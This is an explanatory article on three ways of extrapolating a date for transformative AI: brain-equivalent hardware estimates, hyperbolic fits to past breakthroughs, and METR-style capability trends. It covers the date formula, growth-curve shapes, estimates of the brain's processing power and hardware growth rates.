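# Three ways to extrapolate a date for transformative AI: brain-equivalent hardware, gaps between past breakthroughs, and measured AI capability

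## What an extrapolated date consists of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, and forecasters have since tried to predict when such AI will arrive. Some of the best-known forecasts are extrapolations. The forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown in the past and extends that growth until the quantity reaches a level associated with transformative AI. Forecasters have used three kinds of record: the growth of computing power, the dates of past breakthroughs, and the measured performance of AI systems.

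Forecasts based on computing power start with the human brain, which shows that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. They estimate that amount, then project when computers will provide it at an affordable price. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to predict that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s. Later versions estimate the computation needed to train a brain-like system, which is usually much more than is needed to run one for a moment.

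Forecasts from past breakthroughs use lists of major breakthroughs that run from the origin of life to the information revolution. The gaps between breakthroughs in these lists tend to shrink, and the forecaster estimates when they will reach zero. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the pattern famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted a curve to a list that Kurzweil had used and reported in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that the gaps on this curve reach zero in 2029.

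The remaining method extrapolates from measurements of AI capability. The research organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at four minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extend the trend in time horizons, with adjustments, to the point where AI could replace human programmers. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened) was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030.

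These dates fall within about a decade of one another, but they mark different things. Moravec's date marks the arrival of affordable brain-equivalent hardware. He expected software to keep pace, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better machines. Korotayev's date marks the year in which a formula divides by zero, and he thinks the pace of change will start to slow around then. Kokotajlo and Lifland's date marks a change in how AI companies write software.

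### Four choices

To extrapolate a date from a past record, a forecaster must decide on the event, the quantity to measure, the threshold at which that quantity indicates the event, and the shape of the trend.

The quantity needs a record long enough to show a trend and some connection with the event. It is hard to find one with both. Moravec could draw on a century of falling computing costs, but we can infer little about what a computer can do from its speed alone. METR's time horizon is much more closely related to useful work, but its record begins only in 2019.

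The threshold has to come from an argument, because the event has not happened yet and so is not in the record. Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Kokotajlo used his judgement about how long a task an AI must handle before it can take over a programming team's work. Such arguments leave much room for disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what one measures.

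An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates that differ by three orders of magnitude differ a thousandfold. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures a computer's speed, while FLOP measures the total computation performed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. Forecasters use FLOP/s to estimate what it takes to run a brain-like system and FLOP to estimate what it takes to train one. Moravec used an older unit of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

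### The date formula

If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the other choices combine into one line:

t = t₀ + D × log₂(T/C)

Here t₀ is the present date, C the present level of the quantity, T the threshold and D the doubling time. The quantity still has to grow by a factor of T/C, which takes log₂(T/C) doublings, each lasting D.

In an invented example, the best system scores 10 on some measure at the start of 2026, the event requires a score of 10,240, and the score doubles every 18 months. The score has to grow by a factor of 1,024, which is ten doublings, so the formula gives 2026 + 1.5 × 10 = 2041. If the threshold was set ten times too low, the score needs about 3.3 more doublings, which moves the date about five years later, to 2046. If the threshold was right but the doubling time is three years, the wait doubles and the date becomes 2056.

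Because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, a tenfold error in the threshold can shift the date by only a few years. But in the same example, a threshold uncertain by six orders of magnitude spreads the date over thirty years.

How far a factor of ten shifts the date also depends on which quantity is extrapolated. Sources often give growth as a yearly factor g, which converts to a doubling time of 1/log₂(g) years. *Forecasting*, a chapter of the *AI Safety Atlas* textbook, estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2010, and that hardware performance grows about 1.35 times a year. At these rates, training computation doubles about every six months and grows tenfold in 19 months, while hardware performance takes 2.3 years to double and nearly eight to grow tenfold. Training computation has grown faster than hardware performance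 because developers have also spent more money and used more chips, and a forecaster who extends the faster rate assumes that both trends will continue.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo revised two of the terms. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his threshold, the length of task that an AI must complete with 80% success, from three years of human work to one. In the plain formula, the lower threshold removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which is a little over six months at four months each. The shorter doubling time cuts the remaining wait by more than a quarter. His model also includes other factors, such as AI speeding up AI research, so the formula does not reproduce his dates exactly.

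### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The formula holds for exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks flat for a long time and then very steep. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every step up multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and its slope shows the growth rate. If the line bends upwards, as it did in Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000, the doubling time is getting shorter.

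In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shorten so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, called its singularity. Korotayev's fit is roughly y = 2/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year and y is the number of major breakthroughs per year. For 1829 it gives 2/200, or one breakthrough per century. The rate doubles by 1929, again by 1979 and again by 2004, so these doublings take 100, 50 and 25 years. Further doublings never bring the total above 200 years, and the curve cannot continue past 2029. The forecast depends almost entirely on the fitted singularity date and hardly on the threshold chosen, because the curve reaches every high threshold shortly before the singularity.

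Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, although an exponential has a finite value at every date and therefore no singularity. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary dates along the bottom, an exponential is a straight line, while the hyperbola curves upwards. The hyperbola becomes straight only when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one shows the time left until the singularity. Drawing that chart therefore requires choosing the year of the singularity first, and Korotayev chose the year that gave the closest fit.

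Logistic growth starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) writes it as

N(t) = K N₀ eʳᵗ / (K − N₀ + N₀ eʳᵗ)

where N₀ is the starting level, r the initial growth rate (very nearly, while N₀ is small) and K the ceiling. If K is enormous, it swamps the other terms in the denominator and cancels, which leaves N₀ eʳᵗ, a plain exponential. On a logarithmic vertical axis the logistic curve climbs in a nearly straight line, bends, and runs flat at K. On an ordinary axis it is an S, steepest at half the ceiling; that midpoint is the inflection point.

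Early data cannot separate an exponential from a logistic curve because the ceiling has almost no effect at first. The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is r(1 − N/K), so at 1% of the ceiling it has fallen by only 1%. Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same r, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. When an exponential with the same start and r would have reached 10, the two curves differ by less than 1%, which is far less than the scatter in most measurements of technology. Yet the higher curve later passes 10,000 at almost the same date as the exponential, while the lower one never reaches it.

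Fitting a logistic curve to growth that has not yet leveled off gives a number for the ceiling, but its precision is spurious. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the ceiling from data covering only the early and middle part of the growth, and got an extremely wide range of possible values. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) makes a more general point using the spread of new products. The first buyers may differ so much from later ones that their purchases contain no information about how many later buyers there will be.

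*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and projected a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's own exponential curve keeps rising. Since then, the longest task that any measured model could complete with 80% success has risen from 1.5 hours on April 20 to just over three hours on May 8, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute. The new points count against an early plateau, but they do not establish that the growth is exponential, because an S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling would fit them too.

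Every real exponential trend eventually ends because money, energy, materials or something else runs short. If it levels off before reaching the threshold, the event never comes, at least by that route. A ceiling far above the threshold barely changes the date. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from outside the curve, for instance from studies of how many chips the industry can make.

### What counts as arrival

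Readers of forecasts most often overlook the choice of event, because different events have similar names. The table lists four events that forecasters use, each with a date someone has given for it.

| Event | What has to be true | A date for it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* |
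| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields | About 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses easier criteria, as Sarma and colleagues report |
| AI that beats strong professionals | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (skilled generalist forecasters), if it happens before 2100, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* |
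| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | About 2050 in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, as Sarma and colleagues report |

The definitions differ in scope as well as difficulty. Full automation of coding concerns one occupation and can happen inside a single company before the public sees the system. The professional standard covers every desk job, so one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Its cost limit excludes a system that is capable but too expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute also calls this standard AGI, although the standard requires much more than "most economically valuable work".

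Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so an AI that could do every desk job would not qualify while laws, habits or a shortage of computers kept it out of use. An AI could also qualify without being able to do every desk job, for example if it sped up scientific research enough to remake the economy but was still very bad at some ordinary office work.

Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from measurable change in society. American factories, for example, first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but wide use doesn't mean that society has already changed on the scale of an industrial revolution. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist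 who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

The wording of a question alone can change the date more than any of this. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job.

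## Estimating the brain's processing power

Researchers have to estimate the threshold for brain-equivalent hardware indirectly, because the brain has no processor and runs no instructions. They infer it from the parts of the brain they understand best, from counts of cells and signals, or from the energy the brain uses. Many of their estimates fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and some are far higher.

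### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its job and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. The retina has about 100 million neurons. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres, each of which carries a signal about changes in brightness in one patch of the image. Moravec treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, and calculated as follows:

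1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

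Moravec's estimate depends heavily on scaling by volume in the last step. By his figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. Scaling by volume implies 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron in the brain, but only ten for each neuron in the retina. There is a case for this, because much of the brain's volume consists of the branches that connect neurons, and those connections presumably do much of the processing.

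Moravec conceded that 1,000 instructions a second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes that very efficient programs can reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialized chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Kasparov and the machine played about equally well, so the numbers agree if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Moravec found that plausible, though he added in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone else could do it. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If it was 1/3,000, the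 same match would imply that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ instructions a second, so the check does not show whether the correct figure is 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶.

Moravec's other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. However, this ratio reflects computer buyers' preference for a machine that can run through its whole memory in about a second. Moravec noted that video processors have much less memory for their speed and time-lapse cameras much more, so it is unclear why a brain should have the same ratio.

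### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common approach counts the brain's signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses. There the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The estimate is the number of synapses, times the average number of spikes each receives per second, times the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

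In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. He also assumed that each synapse resets in five milliseconds and so can signal 200 times a second, which gives roughly 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. He estimated that simulating the neurons would take 1,000 calculations per event, or 10¹⁹ a second. But according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does, because modeling a whole region takes far less computation than simulating its individual neurons.

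Few neurons average anywhere near 200 spikes a second. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the most thorough review of the question. He settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use energy. According to one study he relied on, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At Carlsmith's rates, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ synapses receive at most 10¹⁴ spikes a second, about a hundredth of what Kurzweil assumed.

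Carlsmith's count for the synapses works out like this:

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The number of FLOP per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the total, as much as the other two factors together. It is also the hardest factor to narrow, because that requires knowing which details of a synapse matter, and better counting won't reveal that.

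The low figure treats a spike as a single addition, with the computer adding the synapse's strength, a fixed amount, to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling this takes 40 FLOP, and Carlsmith's high figure of 100 leaves some room for other complications.

A brain model must also compute when each neuron fires. For all 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith estimated 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simple units of artificial neural networks, and 10¹⁵ with a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take 10¹⁷. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, adds perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. These estimates span about the same range as the one for synapses, so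 adding them leaves the total at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

These estimates assume that the computer does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regarded this as an engineering problem, since an idle synapse contributes nothing new to the task.

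### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. A brain-based estimate can show that some amount of computation is enough without showing that it is the minimum. He compared this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The same number would be enough for the new bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

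He gave the most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which counts synapses, firing decisions and learning. The functional method is Moravec's approach of finding a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scaling up its computing requirements to the whole brain.

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, calculated in 2016 that the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 2 × 10²² bit erasures a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more FLOP/s than limits of this kind allow, although he did not consider the argument conclusive.

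The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many connections per second the brain can send signals across, then multiplied this by the roughly 600 FLOP that existing computers perform for each transfer. This gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith discussed the method only briefly and had not vetted its estimates.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gave a probability below 10% that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements. He trained as a philosopher, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

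### Levels of emulation

Much higher figures come from research on whole brain emulation. An emulation reproduces a brain's internal processes at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. In their 2008 roadmap for the field, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost at different levels. Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the computer models | FLOP/s |
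|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism. That range still spans seven orders of magnitude in processing power, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

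The high figures do not refute an estimate of 10¹⁵, because an emulation has to copy processes that a program for the same task could skip. For instance, locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. Its electrical behaviour seems to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer can do without simulating the cell.

### Recent estimates

Newer work has not narrowed the range. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most detailed recent review, calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

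They estimated the computing power needed for two models as reference points. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs, slowly leak charge and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken with recent use. They concluded that a human brain modelled in this way would need a very large computing cluster, but one within the capabilities of systems such as xAI's Colossus, whose theoretical peak was already above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Neither model sets an upper bound, because both omit the brain's non-neuronal cells, the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons, and long-term learning, without which the emulated brain could not form new memories.

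The estimate also depends heavily on how the simulation is programmed. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, instead of every 0.1 milliseconds, cuts the required computation by several orders of magnitude, even for the more complex model. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because keeping track of a vast number of separate events also takes computation.

Zanichelli and colleagues also doubt that FLOP/s is the right measure. The American supercomputer El Capitan, which came two decades after Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. For simulations of large brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips. A machine with enough FLOP/s may therefore spend much of its time waiting for data.

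Other writers still use the older numbers. Erdil's 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's computation, the same as Carlsmith's central figure. The essay reuses an existing estimate, so it doesn't independently support that figure.

### Is the retina typical?

Moravec's scaling works only if the rest of the brain does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. One reason to doubt this is that signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, whereas other parts of the brain have many feedback loops. Another is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does some forms of computation that the retina does not.

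The robot vision programs may also have done less than the retina does. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that some of these networks use 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. At that rate, a million output cells would require at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the whole retina.

Yet much simpler models predict these cells' responses almost as well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported in 2016 that one such model's predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real responses to a film. The cells' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with each other, which left little room for a larger model to do better. Perhaps the big networks imitate the retina inefficiently.

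Estimates from other tissue are also close to Moravec's. Kurzweil scaled up a model of how the auditory system locates sounds and got 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, took 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which makes 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. This agreement is some evidence that the retina is not very unusual. But all these models may leave out some of what the tissue does, and for most of the brain nobody knows what task a given circuit performs. For these reasons, Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one.

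### Does a neuron do more than its spikes show?

The synapse count treats a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and then fires or stays silent. But real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branches that can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, there were five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

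The most striking evidence for hidden complexity in neurons comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers. Running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is far above his range for the brain. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from that receptor.

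This network was large enough to predict the neuron's behaviour to the millisecond, but Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller one might also be enough. The result also doesn't show that a neuron can do whatever the network can, just as a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. They proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

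Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a general reason to expect dendritic processing to add little computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, and a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 1,000 places where signals can combine. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a more complicated operation takes 10, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and performs one complicated operation on the sum needs 1,010 FLOP. The total rises to 1,120 FLOP if ten branches first process 100 inputs each and the cell body then combines the results. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total is only about 11 times what the neuron needs without branches.

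The argument has a gap, however, because it compares two models that process every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts computation only when spikes arrive. If the computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could raise that estimate a hundredfold. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

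Besides neurons, the brain contains glia, non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons and respond to activity at synapses. It also uses hormone-like molecules that spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave. These processes matter to what the brain does, but they probably add little to the estimate of its processing power. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of the larger signalling molecules. Carlsmith argues that because most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, they are unlikely to require much additional computation, though this can't be ruled out.

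Experts often disagree because some start with simple models and ask for evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence before leaving anything out. A complete working model of a small nervous system would help settle this disagreement. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Models based on that map now reproduce specific behaviours, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, but researchers still lack the data on how each neuron responds that they would need for a faithful emulation. Since the obstacle is missing data rather than computing power, the difficulty of simulating the worm is no evidence that neurons need a lot of FLOP/s.

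### Does matching the operations match the ability?

In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had software that could make it do what a brain does. Conversely, almost any computer is faster than a brain at arithmetic. Moravec put people's ability to carry out general-purpose calculations at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second.

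This objection does not undermine Carlsmith's estimate, because he claimed only that a certain amount of computation is enough with the right software, and left open how hard that software would be to create. Forecasting a date requires a further argument, such as Moravec's expectation that software would keep pace with hardware.

Erdil treats the brain as proof that four resources are together sufficient: enough computation to run the system, enough computation to train it, as much data as a person takes in, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He argued in March 2025 that developers already had the first three for most tasks, and that the remaining weaknesses of AI systems showed that their algorithms were worse than the brain's in many areas. The brain's algorithm cannot be very long, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, but even a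 short algorithm can be hard to find.

Developers can make up for an algorithm worse than the brain's by using more computation. Erdil expects the developers of the first human-level systems to do this. If he is right, those systems could need more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, even if that is the correct figure for the brain.

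## Projecting hardware growth to the brain's level

After estimating the brain's processing power, a forecaster can project when computers will reach it. The date depends on which computers count and which rate of improvement the forecaster extends. Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip, though people often use the term for any kind of progress in computing. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The speed of the largest machine also depends on how much its owner will spend, so it can rise even when chips do not improve.

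### How fast each quantity grows

In the mid-1970s, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 24 months (Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, 2001). The long-run average has stayed close to that. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and NVIDIA's Blackwell, a 2024 AI chip that joins two pieces of silicon, has 208 billion, which amounts to 26 doublings in 53 years.

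*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the speed of single chips, using data on 102 of NVIDIA's GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 large machines. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers chip prices and the cost of training models.

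| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2024 | 1.4× | 2 years | Counts above |
| Speed of NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU, 2007–2025 | 1.7× | 1.3 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.5× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
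| Hardware cost of those supercomputers | 1.9× | 13 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because budgets have grown. Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which multiply to 5.2. If budgets stayed flat, growth would drop to about 1.5 times a year.

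Price-performance also rises unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a trend to either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

Publicly ranked supercomputers have meanwhile almost stopped growing. The TOP500 list ranks the fastest machines whose owners submit results. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% between June and November 2026 (Weng, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026). At that pace it would take eight years to double. Much of the new hardware goes to AI companies instead. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The leader of the TOP500, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains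 top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which need less circuitry.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, transistors got faster as they got smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described the reason in 1974. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller and lower its voltage by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches about 1.4 times as fast but uses half the power. The chip can then do 2.8 times as much work without running hotter. Kurzweil assumed a larger speedup, with chips that have twice the transistors also running twice as fast. Computing power would then quadruple every 24 months, or double every year.

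This scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because a transistor designed for a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off. Once voltages stopped falling, faster switching meant more heat, and manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds. Transistor counts kept growing, but faster clocks no longer added much to price-performance. Moravec had put the doubling time of computer performance at 12 months in the late 1990s. A later Epoch AI study found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs on the market.

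Engineers recovered some of the lost growth by putting more processors on a chip instead of faster ones. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, explained the trade-off in the comments to his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). A processor's energy use rises roughly with the square of its clock speed, so 100 processors running at a tenth of the speed use as much energy as one fast processor and do ten times the work. This helps only with work that can be divided among many processors. Neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which can be divided very well.

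NVIDIA added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, a year later, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. As a result, NVIDIA's best chips have gained speed almost as quickly as Intel's desktop processors did when they were improving fastest, in the late 1990s. But Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the top chip's power rating rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, and that launch prices rose by 23% a year. Some of the speed gain came from using shorter numbers, which cannot continue indefinitely.

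### Which machine has to reach the target?

The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain. He expected their successors to pass that figure within a decade. But he did not think anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000.

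AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS. To reach 100 million, that has to grow by a factor of 200,000, which is 17.6 doublings. A supercomputer with 3 million MIPS needed only 5.1. The date formula then gives:

| Machine in 1998 | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher's computer, 500 MIPS | 2016 | 2024 | 2042 |
| Supercomputer, 3 million MIPS | 2003 | 2006 | 2011 |

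Slower growth delays both dates and widens the gap between them from about 13 years to 31. Moravec took his own date, the 2020s, from a chart of computing power per $1,000. If growth starts from 500 MIPS, that date corresponds to a doubling time between about 1.25 and 1.8 years.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. The supercomputer dates are from the TOP500. For the $1,000 column, Epoch AI's average for chips sold in late 2025 works out at roughly 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second per $1,000, and the dates assume that this figure doubles every 1.7 years. The last column is an illustration based on an H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with the price spread over four years of continuous use. Electricity, the rest of the server and the owner's profit would add to the cost.

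| Brain estimate | Fastest supercomputer | $1,000 of AI chips | Chip cost per hour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2005 | about 2026 | $0.07 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2008 | about 2032 | $0.74 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2011 | about 2037 | $7.40 |

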